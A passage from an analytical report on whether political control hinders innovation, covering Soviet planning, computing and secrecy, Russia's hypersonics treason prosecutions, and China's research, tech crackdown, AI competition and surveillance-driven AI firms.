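Soviet economists understood that central planning discouraged factories from innovating. Liberman's *Improve Economic Management and Planning* (1962) proposed giving factories only a few binding targets, tying bonuses to profit, and temporarily allowing higher prices for new products to cover their early costs. The government adopted a weaker version in 1965, but ministries kept setting detailed targets and the reform faded.

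Berliner's case rests more on rules and incentives than on measurement. A 1978 review of *The Innovation Decision in Soviet Industry* quotes his warning that anyone who insists on quantitative research at the level of the firm must study some other economy. Figures for the whole economy fit his account but can't confirm it. Western estimates show output per worker growing by about 6% a year in the 1950s, 3% in the 1960s, 2% in the 1970s and 1% in the 1980s. *The Soviet Economic Decline* (Easterly and Fischer, 1995) found that Soviet growth from 1960 to 1989 was the worst in the world after adjusting for each country's investment and education.

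They attribute the decline to falling returns on each new machine, not to failing invention. They estimated that total factor productivity grew at a roughly constant rate from 1950 to 1987. In their account, Soviet industry was unusually bad at substituting machines for workers, so adding machines to a limited workforce soon brought little extra output. Brendan Beare, in *The Soviet Economic Decline Revisited* (2008), found an error in their calculations and reported that correcting it changed the results substantially. The estimate of constant productivity growth is therefore unreliable, and there are also doubts about the official statistics behind it.

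A shortage of research money is a less convincing explanation. According to a passage quoted on the economics blog Nintil, Easterly and Fischer argue that civilian research and development rose substantially between 1959 and 1984. If so, the country was spending more on research while productivity growth slowed, as one would expect if factories had no reason to use the results.

### Copying IBM

Computers were a harder test, because the leading technology changed every few years. Soviet engineers could design good ones, such as Sergei Lebedev's BESM-6 from the late 1960s, a respectable scientific machine by Western standards. But several ministries built computers that could not run each other's programs, and there was little software for any of them. By the end of 1969 the government had decided, despite Lebedev's opposition, to base a common family of machines on IBM's System/360, mainly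 to gain access to the many programs that already ran on it.

IBM announced the System/360 in 1964. The first Soviet versions appeared in the early 1970s, when IBM was already selling its successor. Soviet planners did well with clear targets, and copying the System/360 gave them one, but it also meant that their engineers spent their time working out what IBM had already done.

Microchips followed the same course. In 1962 Khrushchev approved a new centre for microelectronics at Zelenograd, outside Moscow, with research institutes and factories side by side. Chris Miller's *Chip War* (2022) describes how Alexander Shokin, the minister in charge, gave an engineer a Texas Instruments chip and three months to copy it exactly. Copying a single chip was possible, but making millions of reliable ones took very pure materials, precise equipment and workers who had learned from thousands of small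 failures, none of which a stolen chip could provide. Meanwhile, American firms had moved on to the next design.

*Selling the Russians the Rope?* (Gustafson, 1981), a report for the US Defense Department's research agency, distinguished importing hardware from importing expertise. East Germany's experience is consistent with this distinction, since its electronics industry stayed far behind West Germany's despite its spying.

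### The price of secrecy

Soviet organisations also worked under secrecy rules far stricter than any in the West. Mark Harrison argues in *Secret Leviathan* (2023) that, up to a point, secrecy strengthened the state as well as protecting its rulers. Beyond that point, more secrecy still made the regime safer but reduced the state's capacity to get things done. Harrison calls this the secrecy/capacity trade-off. It is close to the control-innovation trade-off, except that the regime was withholding information from its own officials.

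One of his cases comes from the Gulag around 1949. The location of a labour camp had become a closely guarded secret, so a camp could not give its address to the suppliers and banks it had to deal with. Officials spent years working on ways around the rule but never removed it.

Harrison's main measurement comes from the archives of the KGB, the secret police, in Soviet Lithuania. Secret documents needed registers, receipts and inspections, and the registers were also secret, so they needed registers of their own. He found that keeping track of secret papers accounted for about a third of that office's paperwork. The figure can't be applied to the whole government, because a police office handled more secrets than a civilian ministry did. The total cost of secrecy is also hard to calculate. Harrison points out that secrecy hid the trade-off itself from the public, so people outside the system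 couldn't object to it.

### Computers to save the plan

In the 1960s, many Soviet scientists believed that computers could fix the economy's problems without markets or political reform. This belief is the closest precedent for the hope that AI will make central control efficient.

The mathematics dates from 1939, when the Leningrad mathematician Leonid Kantorovich tried to help a plywood trust divide its work among machines of different speeds. His method, now known as linear programming, finds the best use of limited resources. Let x₁, x₂ and so on be the amounts of each product, and c₁, c₂ and so on the value planners put on a unit of each. The method finds the amounts that make the total c₁x₁ + c₂x₂ + … as large as possible without using more of any input than is available.

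An invented example shows why planning involves prices. A region has 100 tonnes of steel and 80 units of labour. A tractor takes 2 tonnes of steel and 1 unit of labour, and planners value it at 3. A plough takes 1 of each, and they value it at 2. The best plan is 20 tractors and 60 ploughs, which uses all the steel and labour and is worth 180. With one more tonne of steel, the best plan becomes 21 tractors and 59 ploughs, worth 181, so a tonne of steel is worth 1. Adding a unit of labour instead also raises the total by 1, so a unit of labour is worth 1 too.

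Kantorovich called these figures objectively determined valuations. A manager who has them doesn't need to know the whole plan, so the centre could publish them and let factories decide the rest. A tractor worth 3 uses inputs worth 3, so it is worth making. A proposed harrow that takes 2 tonnes of steel and 2 units of labour uses inputs worth 4, so planners should accept it only if they value a harrow at 4 or more.

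The trouble was partly ideological. Marxist doctrine derived value from labour alone, whereas Kantorovich's prices also included a charge for scarce steel and machines. He had largely finished a book on the subject by 1942, but it did not appear until 1959. The plan also penalised good results. By Kantorovich's account, the Egorov railway-carriage works in Leningrad used his method to cut sheet metal with much less waste. It then missed its target for handing in scrap, and its superiors demanded a further improvement in metal use that was physically impossible.

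Others wanted to connect the whole country. In 1959 Anatoly Kitov, an engineer colonel, proposed a network of computers in large factories and government agencies to manage the economy. *A lost cyber utopia* (2020) records that Khrushchev never backed it. Kitov had suggested that civilian planners share the military's computers, and the army dismissed him. According to Gerovitch's *Computer Networks in the Soviet Union*, a group of mathematicians, economists and other scientists published a collection titled *Cybernetics in the Service of Communism* in 1961, in time for the party congress. Cybernetics is the study of control and feedback in machines, organisms and organisations.

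The most ambitious plan came from Viktor Glushkov, who directed the Institute of Cybernetics in Kiev. In 1962 he began work on OGAS, a national automated system for collecting and processing economic information. It was to have three levels: a main computer centre in Moscow, up to 200 centres in other cities, and as many as 20,000 terminals in factories and offices. Users would be able to reach the system from any terminal without going through Moscow. Glushkov put the cost at no less than 20 billion roubles and promised it would pay for itself several times over. He warned that without it the planning bureaucracy would have to grow almost fortyfold by 1980.

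Several powerful agencies had reasons to dislike OGAS, Viktor Glushkov's plan for a national computer network to manage the economy. The Central Statistical Administration and Gosplan, the state planning committee, each wanted to control the network, and neither would give way. Accurate reports from factories would have exposed ministries that padded their figures and managers who hid spare capacity. Many economists feared that better computing would entrench the detailed planning they hoped to replace with profit incentives. When the Politburo, the party's ruling committee, considered OGAS in October 1970, the finance minister, Vasily Garbuzov, argued for something much smaller. By Glushkov's account, Garbuzov cited computers he had seen on a poultry farm, which switched on lights and music to make the hens lay. The Politburo denied OGAS the money it needed. Ministries went on to install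 hundreds of their own computer systems, most of which could not exchange data.

Benjamin Peters, in *How Not to Network a Nation* (2016), blames the Soviet failure to build a national computer network on unregulated competition between self-interested institutions. He writes that "the capitalists behaved like socialists while the socialists behaved like capitalists", because the American state paid for shared research while Soviet agencies fought over jurisdiction. Gerovitch (2008), in *InterNyet*, follows the network proposals through the party and government agencies that had to approve them, and concludes that the reformers were trying to change the government with "a technological tool whose uses the government itself defined".

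Politics stopped OGAS before the limits of Soviet computing came into play, when the Politburo refused the money. Those limits were real. Computers were scarce and unreliable, the economy produced millions of different goods, and nobody could have solved Kantorovich's problem for all of them. But a partial network would have been useful even without a perfect plan, and the armed forces built long-distance computer networks for air and missile defence in these years, so the country could connect computers when its leaders agreed on the purpose. With funding, OGAS might still have failed, because it would have lacked honest reports from managers and the kind of local knowledge Hayek described. Far more powerful computers would solve Glushkov's technical problem but would not address Garbuzov's objection.

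### Control, planning or money?

The Soviet Union did best where leaders badly wanted one thing, funded it, and could see for themselves whether it worked, as with fighters, bombers, the atomic bomb and the first satellite. It did worse in wheat breeding, consumer goods and commercial computers, where these conditions did not all hold. There are at least four problems with attributing this pattern to political control.

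Priority may explain much of the gap between military and civilian innovation, since weapons got the best people and materials and civilian factories got what was left. The economic historian Robert Allen argues that the arms race drew research away from civilian innovation and slowed productivity growth after 1970. Easterly and Fischer's finding that civilian research rose counts against this, although spending is a poor measure of where the good engineers went. Priority also did not guarantee success. The N1 moon rocket had a narrow goal that anyone could check, but all four of its launches between 1969 and 1972 failed. Korolev had quarrelled with the country's leading engine designer, and the programme had a smaller budget than the American one.

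Several successes also followed foreign examples. The first Soviet atomic bomb copied an American design, and fast growth in the 1930s came largely from building industries that already existed elsewhere, which is exploitation more than exploration. Allen's simulations suggest that the state terror that accompanied farm collectivisation raised growth only slightly, and that the policies that mattered most for growth did not need it.

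The Soviet record also combines the effects of central planning with those of dictatorship. Factory directors lost bonuses for trying new product models because of output targets, which a one-party state can abolish. Hungary dropped compulsory targets for its firms in 1968 while keeping communist rule. On this reading, the factories' experience is evidence about planning, and the harm from political control shows most clearly in biology under Lysenko.

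Some of the best Soviet work had no narrow goal. Lev Landau won a Nobel Prize for the theory of liquid helium, and Nikolai Basov and Alexander Prokhorov shared one for the research behind the laser. Mathematics and theoretical physics needed little equipment, colleagues could judge the work without asking the party, and the state mostly left the content alone. This supports the view that freedom to choose problems matters, but it also shows that a dictatorship can tolerate a good deal of that freedom in fields where officials see no threat. The Soviet Union usually fell behind in turning such discoveries into products.

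### The hypersonics cases

Russia has abandoned central planning, but it again prosecutes the weapons scientists it depends on. President Putin boasts that the country leads the world in hypersonic missiles, which fly at more than five times the speed of sound. Since 2015 the security service, the FSB, has brought treason cases against 11 physicists in or near that field, according to *The Old to Prison, the Young to the Exit* (2026), an article in T-invariant, an outlet for Russian scientists who oppose the war in Ukraine. Three of the 11 have died. The arrests since 2022 centre on the Khristianovich Institute of Theoretical and Applied Mechanics in Novosibirsk.

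| Scientist | Workplace | Age at arrest | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anatoly Maslov | Khristianovich Institute | 75 | 14 years |
| Dmitry Kolker | Institute of Laser Physics | 54 | died of cancer days after arrest |
| Alexander Shiplyuk | Khristianovich Institute (director) | 55 | 15 years |
| Valery Zvegintsev | Khristianovich Institute | 79 | 12.5 years, under appeal |
| Vladislav Galkin | Tomsk Polytechnic University | 68 | 12.5 years, under appeal |

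The courts try these cases in secret, so outsiders cannot judge the evidence. Supporters say the security services had cleared the scientists' papers and conference trips in advance, according to Trevelyan's Reuters report *Two Russian hypersonic scientists get long jail terms at closed-door treason trial* (2026). Kommersant's *Медэкспертиза назначена осужденному за госизмену сибирскому физику* (2026) reports that the case against Zvegintsev and Galkin may have begun with an article on gas dynamics in an Iranian journal. Their appeal opened on 29 October 2026, and the court adjourned it so that doctors could examine Galkin.

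In a 2023 open letter, the institute's staff wrote that their work under state contracts was judged by publications and conference talks, any of which could now lead to a treason charge. Young researchers asked the regional FSB where the limits lay and, according to T-invariant, were in effect told to work well and do nothing bad. One of the institute's scientists told the outlet that the FSB was simply meeting its performance targets. If so, investigators are rewarded for arrests as Soviet managers were for tonnage, and no one is judged on the damage to missile research.

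The evidence of that damage is mostly testimony. In a July 2022 letter quoted in JURIST's *Scientist in Russia hypersonic missile program jailed, accused of treason* (2022), the institute described an "unprecedented outflow of young scientists" from the field. An anonymous colleague knows of three who left after the arrests. Nobody has published a count. Russia still tests and fires new missiles, but these rest on research from years ago and are weak evidence about the next generation. The arrests have also reached younger scientists. The Moscow Times' *Moscow Judge Orders Detention of Space Researcher on Treason Allegations* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the police detained Maxim Kravchuk, a 35-year-old aerodynamics specialist at a research institute of the state space agency.

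Shiplyuk has asked the authorities to set up something like the old sharashkas so that he could continue his research. They have not, and he works in the sewing shop of a penal colony in Syktyvkar, without access to scientific books. His son, who began his career at the same institute, has left for a job in IT.

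## How has China innovated under one-party rule?

China's Communist Party has governed since 1949 without competitive elections, and it imprisons people who organise against it. Yet China now leads the world in many fields of research and manufacturing where the Soviet Union never came close. This makes China the strongest case against a simple trade-off in which tight political control always prevents innovation.

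### Where China stands

The Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI) tracks research in 74 technologies of military or economic importance by counting papers in the most-cited 10%. Between 2021 and 2025, China published more of these papers than any other country in 69 of the 74 technologies, up from 66 between 2020 and 2024 and from three of the 64 that ASPI covered for 2003 to 2007. In the Nature Index (2026), which counts articles in about 180 selected journals and conferences, China's output rose 22.4% between 2024 and 2025, compared with 4.2% for the United States. Nine of the ten institutions with the highest output are Chinese, and the other is Harvard.

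Highly cited papers are a better sign of research effort than of working technology, as ASPI acknowledges. Chinese researchers also cite one another unusually often. When the economists Shumin Qiu, Claudia Steinwender and Pierre Azoulay corrected for this in 2024, China fell to fourth place, behind the United States, Britain and Germany. A country can also publish a great deal about a machine it can't yet build well. China ranks first in research on advanced aircraft engines, according to e-mc2.gr's *China leads research in 90% of crucial technologies*, but its C919 airliner flies on engines from an American-French joint venture.

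China's lead in batteries extends to manufacturing. The Chinese firms CATL and BYD supplied about 55% of the batteries in the world's new electric vehicles in 2025, according to the consultancy SNE Research. Much of their output uses lithium iron phosphate, a material that John Goodenough's laboratory at the University of Texas developed in the 1990s. Western carmakers thought it stored too little energy. Chinese firms cut its cost, then packed the cells more tightly to recover much of the lost driving range.

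Drug development has followed a similar course more recently. Bloomberg counted over 1,250 new Chinese drug candidates entering development in 2024, close to the American figure of about 1,440. That September, the Chinese company Akeso reported that its drug ivonescimab had held back lung cancer for a median of 11.1 months in a Chinese trial, against 5.8 months for Merck's Keytruda, one of the world's best-selling medicines. Ivonescimab blocks two targets with a single molecule. This was a real advance, but scientists in Japan and the United States had identified the targets, and older drugs already attacked them separately.

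The gap between Chinese and American AI models depends heavily on the measure used. Stanford University's annual AI index put the best American model only 2.7% ahead in March 2026, according to The Next Web (2026). CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, estimated a month later that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier. In July the Beijing company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) placed in the top tier worldwide. The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code* also reports that the model did much worse in mathematics.

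| Test | Chinese model | American model | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arena, general text (March 2026) | ByteDance's Dola-Seed-2.0-Preview: 1,464 | Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6: 1,503 | The Next Web |
| CAISI's set of benchmarks (April 2026) | DeepSeek V4 Pro | about 8 months ahead | CAISI |
| Arena, front-end coding (July 2026) | Kimi K3: 1,679 | Anthropic's Claude Fable 5: 1,631 | The Decoder |
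| FrontierMath Tier 4, very hard mathematics | Kimi K3: about 39% | best models: close to 90% | The Decoder |

The 2.7% figure is close to meaningless because Arena's scale has no natural zero. Arena asks people to compare two models' answers without knowing which model wrote which, and turns their votes into scores like those of chess players. The difference between two scores is meaningful, because a model that scores d points higher than another should win a share 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)) of their comparisons, or about 56% for a 39-point difference. Ordinary users could therefore barely tell the two models apart, but on the hardest mathematics the best American models solved more than twice as many problems as Kimi K3.

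### The first thirty years

Under Mao Zedong the party ran science much as Stalin had, with similar results. Soviet advisers helped start the nuclear programme before Moscow withdrew them in 1960. China tested an atomic bomb in October 1964 and a hydrogen bomb less than three years later. In June 1968, during the Cultural Revolution, a mob beat to death Yao Tongbin, a leading specialist in missile materials. The prime minister, Zhou Enlai, then drew up a list of weapons scientists for the army to protect.

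Another protected project produced artemisinin, the most important Chinese medical discovery of the period. In 1967 the military began a secret search for a malaria drug for its North Vietnamese allies. A team under Tu Youyou went through old Chinese remedies and extracted the drug, which has since saved millions of lives. Tu won a Nobel Prize for the work in 2015. As with Soviet bombers, the leadership badly wanted the result and could see whether it worked.

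Outside these projects, the damage was enormous. False harvest reports worsened the famine that followed the Great Leap Forward, Mao's campaign for rapid industrialisation. Universities held no competitive entrance examinations from 1966 to 1977, so China lost much of a generation of scientists.

### Freedom for engineers, prison for organisers

Deng Xiaoping, who took over after Mao's death, gave scientists more freedom to do their work, but the state still punished political dissent. At a national science conference in March 1978, he declared that scientists belonged to the working class, so they were no longer politically suspect. He wanted them to have at least five-sixths of their working time for their own work, free of political meetings. In October 1979, a Beijing court sentenced Wei Jingsheng, an electrician who had put up a poster calling for democracy, to 15 years in prison.

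Over the following decade the party loosened its hold on technical and economic decisions. It opened special economic zones where local officials could try out market rules. From 1985 it cut the guaranteed budgets of state research institutes to make them find customers, which addressed the separation between laboratory and factory that Berliner had criticised in the Soviet Union. In 1988 it amended the constitution to permit private companies. Local governments competed for investment, and the economists Chong-En Bai, Chang-Tai Hsieh and Zheng Song argue that this competition made even cronyism useful, because officials helped favoured private firms get round bad rules and a firm that got no help in one city could look for it in another.

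Scientists could influence policy if they kept to technical matters. In March 1986 four veterans of the weapons programmes wrote directly to Deng to urge investment in advanced technology. Deng approved the idea within days, and it became the 863 Programme, which funded Chinese high technology for decades. But in January 1987 the party expelled the astrophysicist Fang Lizhi, vice-president of a leading science university, for encouraging students to demand democracy. After the army killed protesters in Beijing in June 1989, he took refuge in the American embassy for a year before going into exile.

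Business people faced the same limit. Wan Runnan had built Stone, one of China's first successful private computer companies, and he supported the 1989 protesters. He fled to France, while Stone carried on without him and later listed its shares in Hong Kong. The party could remove an independent founder and keep his company because many other entrepreneurs wanted to get rich and did not want to follow Wan into politics.

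### Scale, scope and Hong Kong

Yasheng Huang, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, explains China's success through what he calls scale and scope. Scale includes the size of a country's land area, population and government, according to *The Rise and Fall of the EAST*, Jesus College, Cambridge's account of a lecture he gave before his 2023 book of that name (EAST stands for exams, autocracy, stability and technology). Scope is the variety of a country's ideas, people and organisations. In The China Project's interview *The Rise and Fall of the EAST* (2023), the host links scale and scope to the contrast between authoritarianism and pluralism. A country needs scope to come up with new ideas and scale to apply them widely.

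Huang blames imperial China's loss of scope on the keju, the civil service examination that emperors used from the Sui dynasty until 1905. Santikarn reports on another talk in which Huang said the examination enlarged the state and consolidated political unity. It also drew able men into studying the same texts for the same career. In Huang's data on historical inventions, Chinese creativity peaked between the Han and Sui dynasties, when the country was divided, and declined after reunification. This is suggestive, but ancient inventions are hard to date and count, and a long decline has many possible causes.

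On this account, the reform era combined a large state with unusual variety. Huang argues that much of the variety came from abroad, through foreign investors, foreign universities and above all Hong Kong. His essay in the Taipei Times (2023) cites the historian Loren Graham, who blames Russia's failure to profit from inventions such as the laser on a lack of entrepreneurs. Post-1978 China had entrepreneurs, but its courts could not protect them from officials and its state banks did not finance them well. Huang argues that Hong Kong supplied both the law and the finance.

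Huang's main example is the computer maker Lenovo. The Chinese Academy of Sciences founded it in 1984 and provided its first funding. In 1988 a Hong Kong firm put HK$900,000 into a joint venture with it. Lenovo moved its legal home to Hong Kong in 1993 and listed on its stock exchange in 1994, when the city was still a British colony. Other companies registered in the Cayman Islands or the British Virgin Islands. Of the nine Chinese firms among the world's 20 largest technology companies in 2018, six had such connections. Naspers, a South African media group, was an early backer of Tencent. Huang concludes that China always relied on the rule of law and market finance, which its entrepreneurs found elsewhere.

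Offshore registration is weaker evidence for Huang's account than it looks. China restricted foreign ownership of internet companies, so founders who wanted American venture capital set up foreign holding companies and tied them to the Chinese business by contract. They would have needed to do this even if Chinese courts had been excellent. Huawei and BYD also became world leaders while legally based in mainland China. CATL fits Huang's account better. Its founder, Robin Zeng, learned the business at ATL, a Hong Kong battery company that had licensed American patents and was later bought by a Japanese company.

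After Beijing imposed a national security law on Hong Kong in 2020, Huang also predicted that China would soon "pay a steep price" for losing its safe harbour. So far he looks wrong about the financial side. Companies raised more money from new listings in Hong Kong in 2025 than on any other exchange, including several billion dollars for CATL, and the AI developers Z.AI and MiniMax listed there in January 2026. The legal side is harder to judge, since a founder can raise money in Hong Kong and still doubt that its courts would protect him against Beijing. BeiGene, one of the three biotechnology firms that Huang profiles in his book, moved its legal home to Switzerland in 2025 and renamed itself BeOne.

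China's need for foreign training may also be shrinking. In 2025, Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of Stanford University traced the careers of the researchers behind DeepSeek's main papers and found that more than half had studied and worked only in China.

### The case that political freedom was unnecessary

Other scholars draw the opposite lesson from the same record. Jin Keyu of the London School of Economics argues that China grew through its own model and did not need the Western rule of law or market finance. The economist Eswar Prasad wrote in 2019 that Hong Kong no longer mattered much to China, because its economy had gone from about a fifth the size of the mainland's in 1997 to about a thirtieth in 2018. Huang cites both arguments but rejects them, replying that one might as well call the US Constitution useless because it has no GDP. The party agrees with Jin. Xi Jinping, its leader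 since 2012, said in 2023 that China's path had disproved the idea that modernisation means Westernisation.

The party has a strong case on engineering and manufacturing. China's progress has lasted four decades, too long to be luck, and no democracy of comparable income comes close to its position in batteries or telecommunications equipment. But the record can't show what a freer China would have achieved. South Korea and Taiwan also industrialised quickly under dictatorships, then became democracies from the late 1980s and kept advancing until they made the world's most advanced chips. This suggests that dictatorship didn't hinder their catching up, and that they didn't need it to keep advancing.

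Jin and the party also treat political freedom as one thing, but Chinese scientists and entrepreneurs gained a great deal of freedom after 1978 to choose projects, change jobs, study abroad and start firms. China has innovated without elections or an opposition, but that doesn't show whether it could have done so without these other freedoms. Researchers can study that question by looking at occasions when the party took some of them away.

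### What blocking Google cost inventors

On 1 June 2014 China blocked Google and all its services. Scientific databases and other websites stayed open, so inventors could in principle still reach the same knowledge. In *Shadow of the great firewall*, Zheng and Wang (2020) used the sudden block to measure what a search engine contributes to invention.

Zheng and Wang matched inventors in China who had filed patents in the United States with inventors of similar patents in Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Hong Kong and Singapore, then compared how each group's patents changed after China blocked Google. The inventors in China began to draw on knowledge closer to what they already knew, both in the technologies they combined and in the ideas they used. The economic value of their inventions fell by about 8%, or $57,000 per invention, relative to the others. Zheng and Wang think Google had helped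 people find and absorb unfamiliar knowledge, as well as making familiar knowledge easier to look up.

The loss was smaller for inventors with many collaborators, who could ask a colleague instead, and larger in fields close to basic science. Both patterns fit the explanation that lost information caused the fall, but something else that happened only in China in 2014 could have contributed. Inventors who file American patents probably relied on Google more than most, so the 8% is a poor guide to the effect on the average Chinese inventor. That estimate also leaves out the effect of the rest of the censorship system, which was already in place before June 2014 and affected everyone in the sample.

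### Professors who follow their deans

In *Power and the Direction of Research*, Acemoglu, Yang and Zhou (2022) study a form of control inside Chinese universities. Department heads decide on funding and promotions with little outside review, and each department also has a Communist Party secretary who can often veto appointments. Academics who depend on these people may change what they study to please them.

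The study covers about 42,000 academics in social science departments at 109 leading universities from 1990 to 2019. It compares the wording of each academic's papers in a given year with everything each department head has published so far, giving more weight to words that are rare in other papers. It records the closest match and tracks how this similarity changes when the head takes office.

Similarity rose by about 7% almost at once and stayed higher for at least four years. It had not been rising beforehand, so universities were not simply choosing heads whose interests the department was already taking up. A new head in the same discipline at another university had no effect, and a national prize for a star researcher had none either. Academics were therefore responding to the person who controlled their careers rather than to fashion in the field. Party secretaries with an academic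 record had about three times as much influence as department heads, although that estimate is imprecise.

Researchers produced lower-quality work when they made it more like their department head's. When a head with a below-average publication record replaced an above-average one, citations to the department's papers fell by 19.7%. When an above-average head replaced a below-average one, citations rose by 7.6%. The whole effect came from the papers most similar to the new head's own. Researchers also imitated weak heads more than strong ones, an example of the trade-off between loyalty and competence far below the level of ministers.

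Jia, Nie and Xiao (2019), in *Power and Publications in Chinese Academia*, found a related distortion among deans of economics schools. Becoming a dean led a person to publish 0.7 more articles a year, mainly with colleagues at the same university and often on topics outside the dean's previous field. Colleagues probably added the dean's name to papers or worked on the dean's behalf. The effect was smaller at top universities and in leading journals.

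How far this reflects one-party rule is less clear. Acemoglu and colleagues repeated their analysis in Singapore, where universities follow British and American models, and found no shift towards new heads' research. They take this as a sign that Chinese politics is responsible. But one party has governed Singapore since 1959, so the comparison points at least as much to how universities are run. An authoritarian government could let outsiders review university promotions and stay in power. Within China, though, politics did make matters worse, since new heads' influence grew at universities that had recently dismissed academics for their views. Only three of the 38 departments with such dismissals were in the natural sciences, so the results may be weak evidence about physics or engineering.

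### The crackdown on technology companies

In October 2020 Jack Ma, the founder of the e-commerce company Alibaba, criticised China's financial regulators in a speech in Shanghai and accused the country's banks of thinking like pawnshops. Days later the authorities halted what would have been the largest stock market listing in history, that of his payments and lending company, Ant Group. In April 2021 regulators fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan, about $2.8 billion, for abusing its market position. They then investigated the ride-hailing company Didi days after it had listed in New York, banned for-profit tutoring in school subjects, and limited children to three hours of online games a week.

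Some of these measures had ordinary justifications. Ant had helped arrange very large consumer loans while carrying little of the risk, and American and European regulators were also pursuing large platforms. The Chinese campaign differed in its speed and in the absence of any court that could stop it. Its timing also fits the political replacement effect, since Ma controlled a payment system with around a billion users and had begun to criticize the state in public.

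Chinese technology companies lost more than a trillion dollars in market value. The effect on new companies is harder to establish. The Financial Times reported in 2024 that the number of start-ups founded each year had fallen from 51,302 in 2018 to 1,202 in 2023, according to the data company IT Juzi. That drop is implausibly large. Companies tend to enter such databases when they seek money or publicity, so counts for the most recent years are always too low. The decline also began in 2019, before Ma's speech.

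Venture capital and private equity investment in China reached a record of about 1.4 trillion yuan in 2021, even though the crackdown was then at its height, according to the research firm Zero2IPO. Money was moving out of consumer internet companies and into chips, biotechnology and other fields that the government favoured. By 2023 the total had halved, but interest rates had risen across the world, and global venture funding fell by about 60% over the same two years, according to CB Insights. China's zero-Covid lockdowns and property slump also discouraged investors. The crackdown probably reduced the number of people willing to start a consumer internet business, but these totals don't show how much of the fall in investment it caused.

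The government became more supportive of private business once growth slowed. In July 2023 it published a 31-point plan to help private firms. In February 2025 Xi invited leading entrepreneurs to a televised meeting, among them Ma, Zeng of CATL and Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek. A law promoting the private economy took effect that May and promised equal treatment and protection of property. Private investment in buildings and equipment nevertheless fell by about 6% in 2025, or about 2% excluding property development. Nobody can hold the ruler to such promises, which is the problem Acemoglu and Robinson described. Founders saw Ma disappear from public view for months in 2020, and they know that bringing him back was also Xi's decision alone.

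### Are the provinces still experimenting?

Frey argues that this kind of recentralisation has caused provincial experimentation to wither. He says licences, credit and contracts now go to politically reliable conglomerates, and anti-corruption campaigns have made loyalty a condition of survival. The most inventive firms, such as DeepSeek, tend to lack strong connections.

On policy, the evidence supports him. The political scientist Sebastian Heilmann counted about 500 provincial pilot projects in 2010 and about 70 in 2016. Officials who fear investigation have good reason to avoid trying anything unusual. However, the older experiments may have been less informative than they seemed. Shaoda Wang and David Yang found that more than 80% of China's policy experiments since 1980 took place in localities that were better off than average, where officials also put in extra effort. Under those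 conditions, an experiment tends to succeed whether or not the policy is good.

Industrial experimentation has held up much better. In 2020 the city government of Hefei put 7 billion yuan into NIO, an electric car company that was close to running out of money, and NIO recovered. Local governments have since invested heavily in electric vehicles, robots and AI. In July 2025 Xi complained that every province seemed to want the same few industries. His complaint is evidence that local officials still take initiative, but it also supports a weaker version of Frey's thesis. Provinces that back the industries Beijing has already named are competing to scale up known technologies. This competition is very good at lowering car prices but much less likely to produce a technology that Beijing hasn't thought of.

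### Catching up and leading

The trade-off in China appears limited to a few areas. The best-measured losses are in social science and in inventions that draw on distant knowledge, and the crackdown fell mainly on businesses whose owners had become powerful. Chinese institutions hold nine of the top ten places in the Nature Index overall, but American institutions hold nine of the top ten in social science. Part of that gap reflects which journals the index covers, but social science is also the field where honest findings pose the greatest risk to the party.

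Political control probably hinders innovation more at the frontier than in catching up, though the evidence is thin. Blocking Google did the most harm in fields close to basic science, where inventors rely on the newest ideas from elsewhere. The battery material lithium iron phosphate and the two targets of the cancer drug ivonescimab came from foreign laboratories, and Chinese firms then did more with them than anyone else. The AI model Kimi K3 also fits this pattern, since it ranked first in a well-understood kind of programming but was far behind in the hardest mathematics.

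AI is a poor test of how political control affects innovation, however, because Chinese developers are short of computing power for reasons unrelated to domestic politics. The United States has about 74% of the world's computing capacity and restricts sales of its best chips to China (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US*). Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to at least 12 if it loses all access to computing overseas (The Business Times, 2026, *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*). A shortage of chips may explain some of the gap in mathematics.

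Chinese developers also still learn from American models. In September 2026 US agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Moonshot, of distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. China's foreign ministry called the accusation groundless. *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (AsiaOne, 2026), a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, describes increasingly sophisticated distillation methods. *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (The News International, 2026) reports that American countermeasures and chip rules are delaying Z.AI's next flagship model. Like the Stasi's industrial spying, distillation narrows the gap quickly, but a developer that depends on it needs someone else's better model to learn from.

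Chinese laboratories have also done original work. An analyst Osmonbekov quotes credits them with algorithms that cut the computation needed for attention, the calculation by which a language model relates each piece of text to the others, by a factor of about ten. They developed these methods because they were short of chips. Liang started DeepSeek without being ordered to, paid for it with profits from his hedge fund, and let the young researchers he hired largely choose their own projects.

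## Do surveillance contracts make AI firms more inventive?

Unlike DeepSeek, many Chinese AI companies have grown by selling to the police. In August 2018, a municipal police department in Heilongjiang province ordered a facial recognition system covering at least 30 million people. Drawing on thousands of similar contracts, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) argue in *AI-tocracy* that control and innovation can reinforce each other, with the police getting better at preventing protest and the companies developing more products.

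Beraja and colleagues argue that facial recognition reverses the political replacement effect because it strengthens a ruler's hold on power, which gives him a reason to pay for more of it instead of blocking it. They add that a ruler who needs a steady supply of AI also has a reason not to seize the firms that make it, which would ease the firms' fear of expropriation. They think something similar happened with Soviet aerospace and with chemistry in imperial Germany.

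### Unrest and police orders

Beraja and colleagues combined data on unrest, government purchases and innovation in China. They found 9,267 local protests, demands and threats between 2014 and 2020 in GDELT, a database of events extracted automatically from news reports. They also searched almost three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019 and found 28,023 that police and other security bodies had placed with facial recognition firms. To measure innovation, they used the official register in which Chinese firms must enter new software and major upgrades. They identified 7,837 facial recognition firms, of which 14% had won at least one contract.

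Police bought more facial recognition technology after unrest. A rise of one standard deviation in a prefecture's unrest, about 18 events in a quarter, was associated with roughly 0.7 more police contracts there in the next quarter, compared with an average of 1.7. A prefecture is usually a city with its surrounding counties. Police also bought more high-resolution cameras after unrest. In the year after a police force bought AI, it hired fewer officers, and more of its recruits went to desk jobs.

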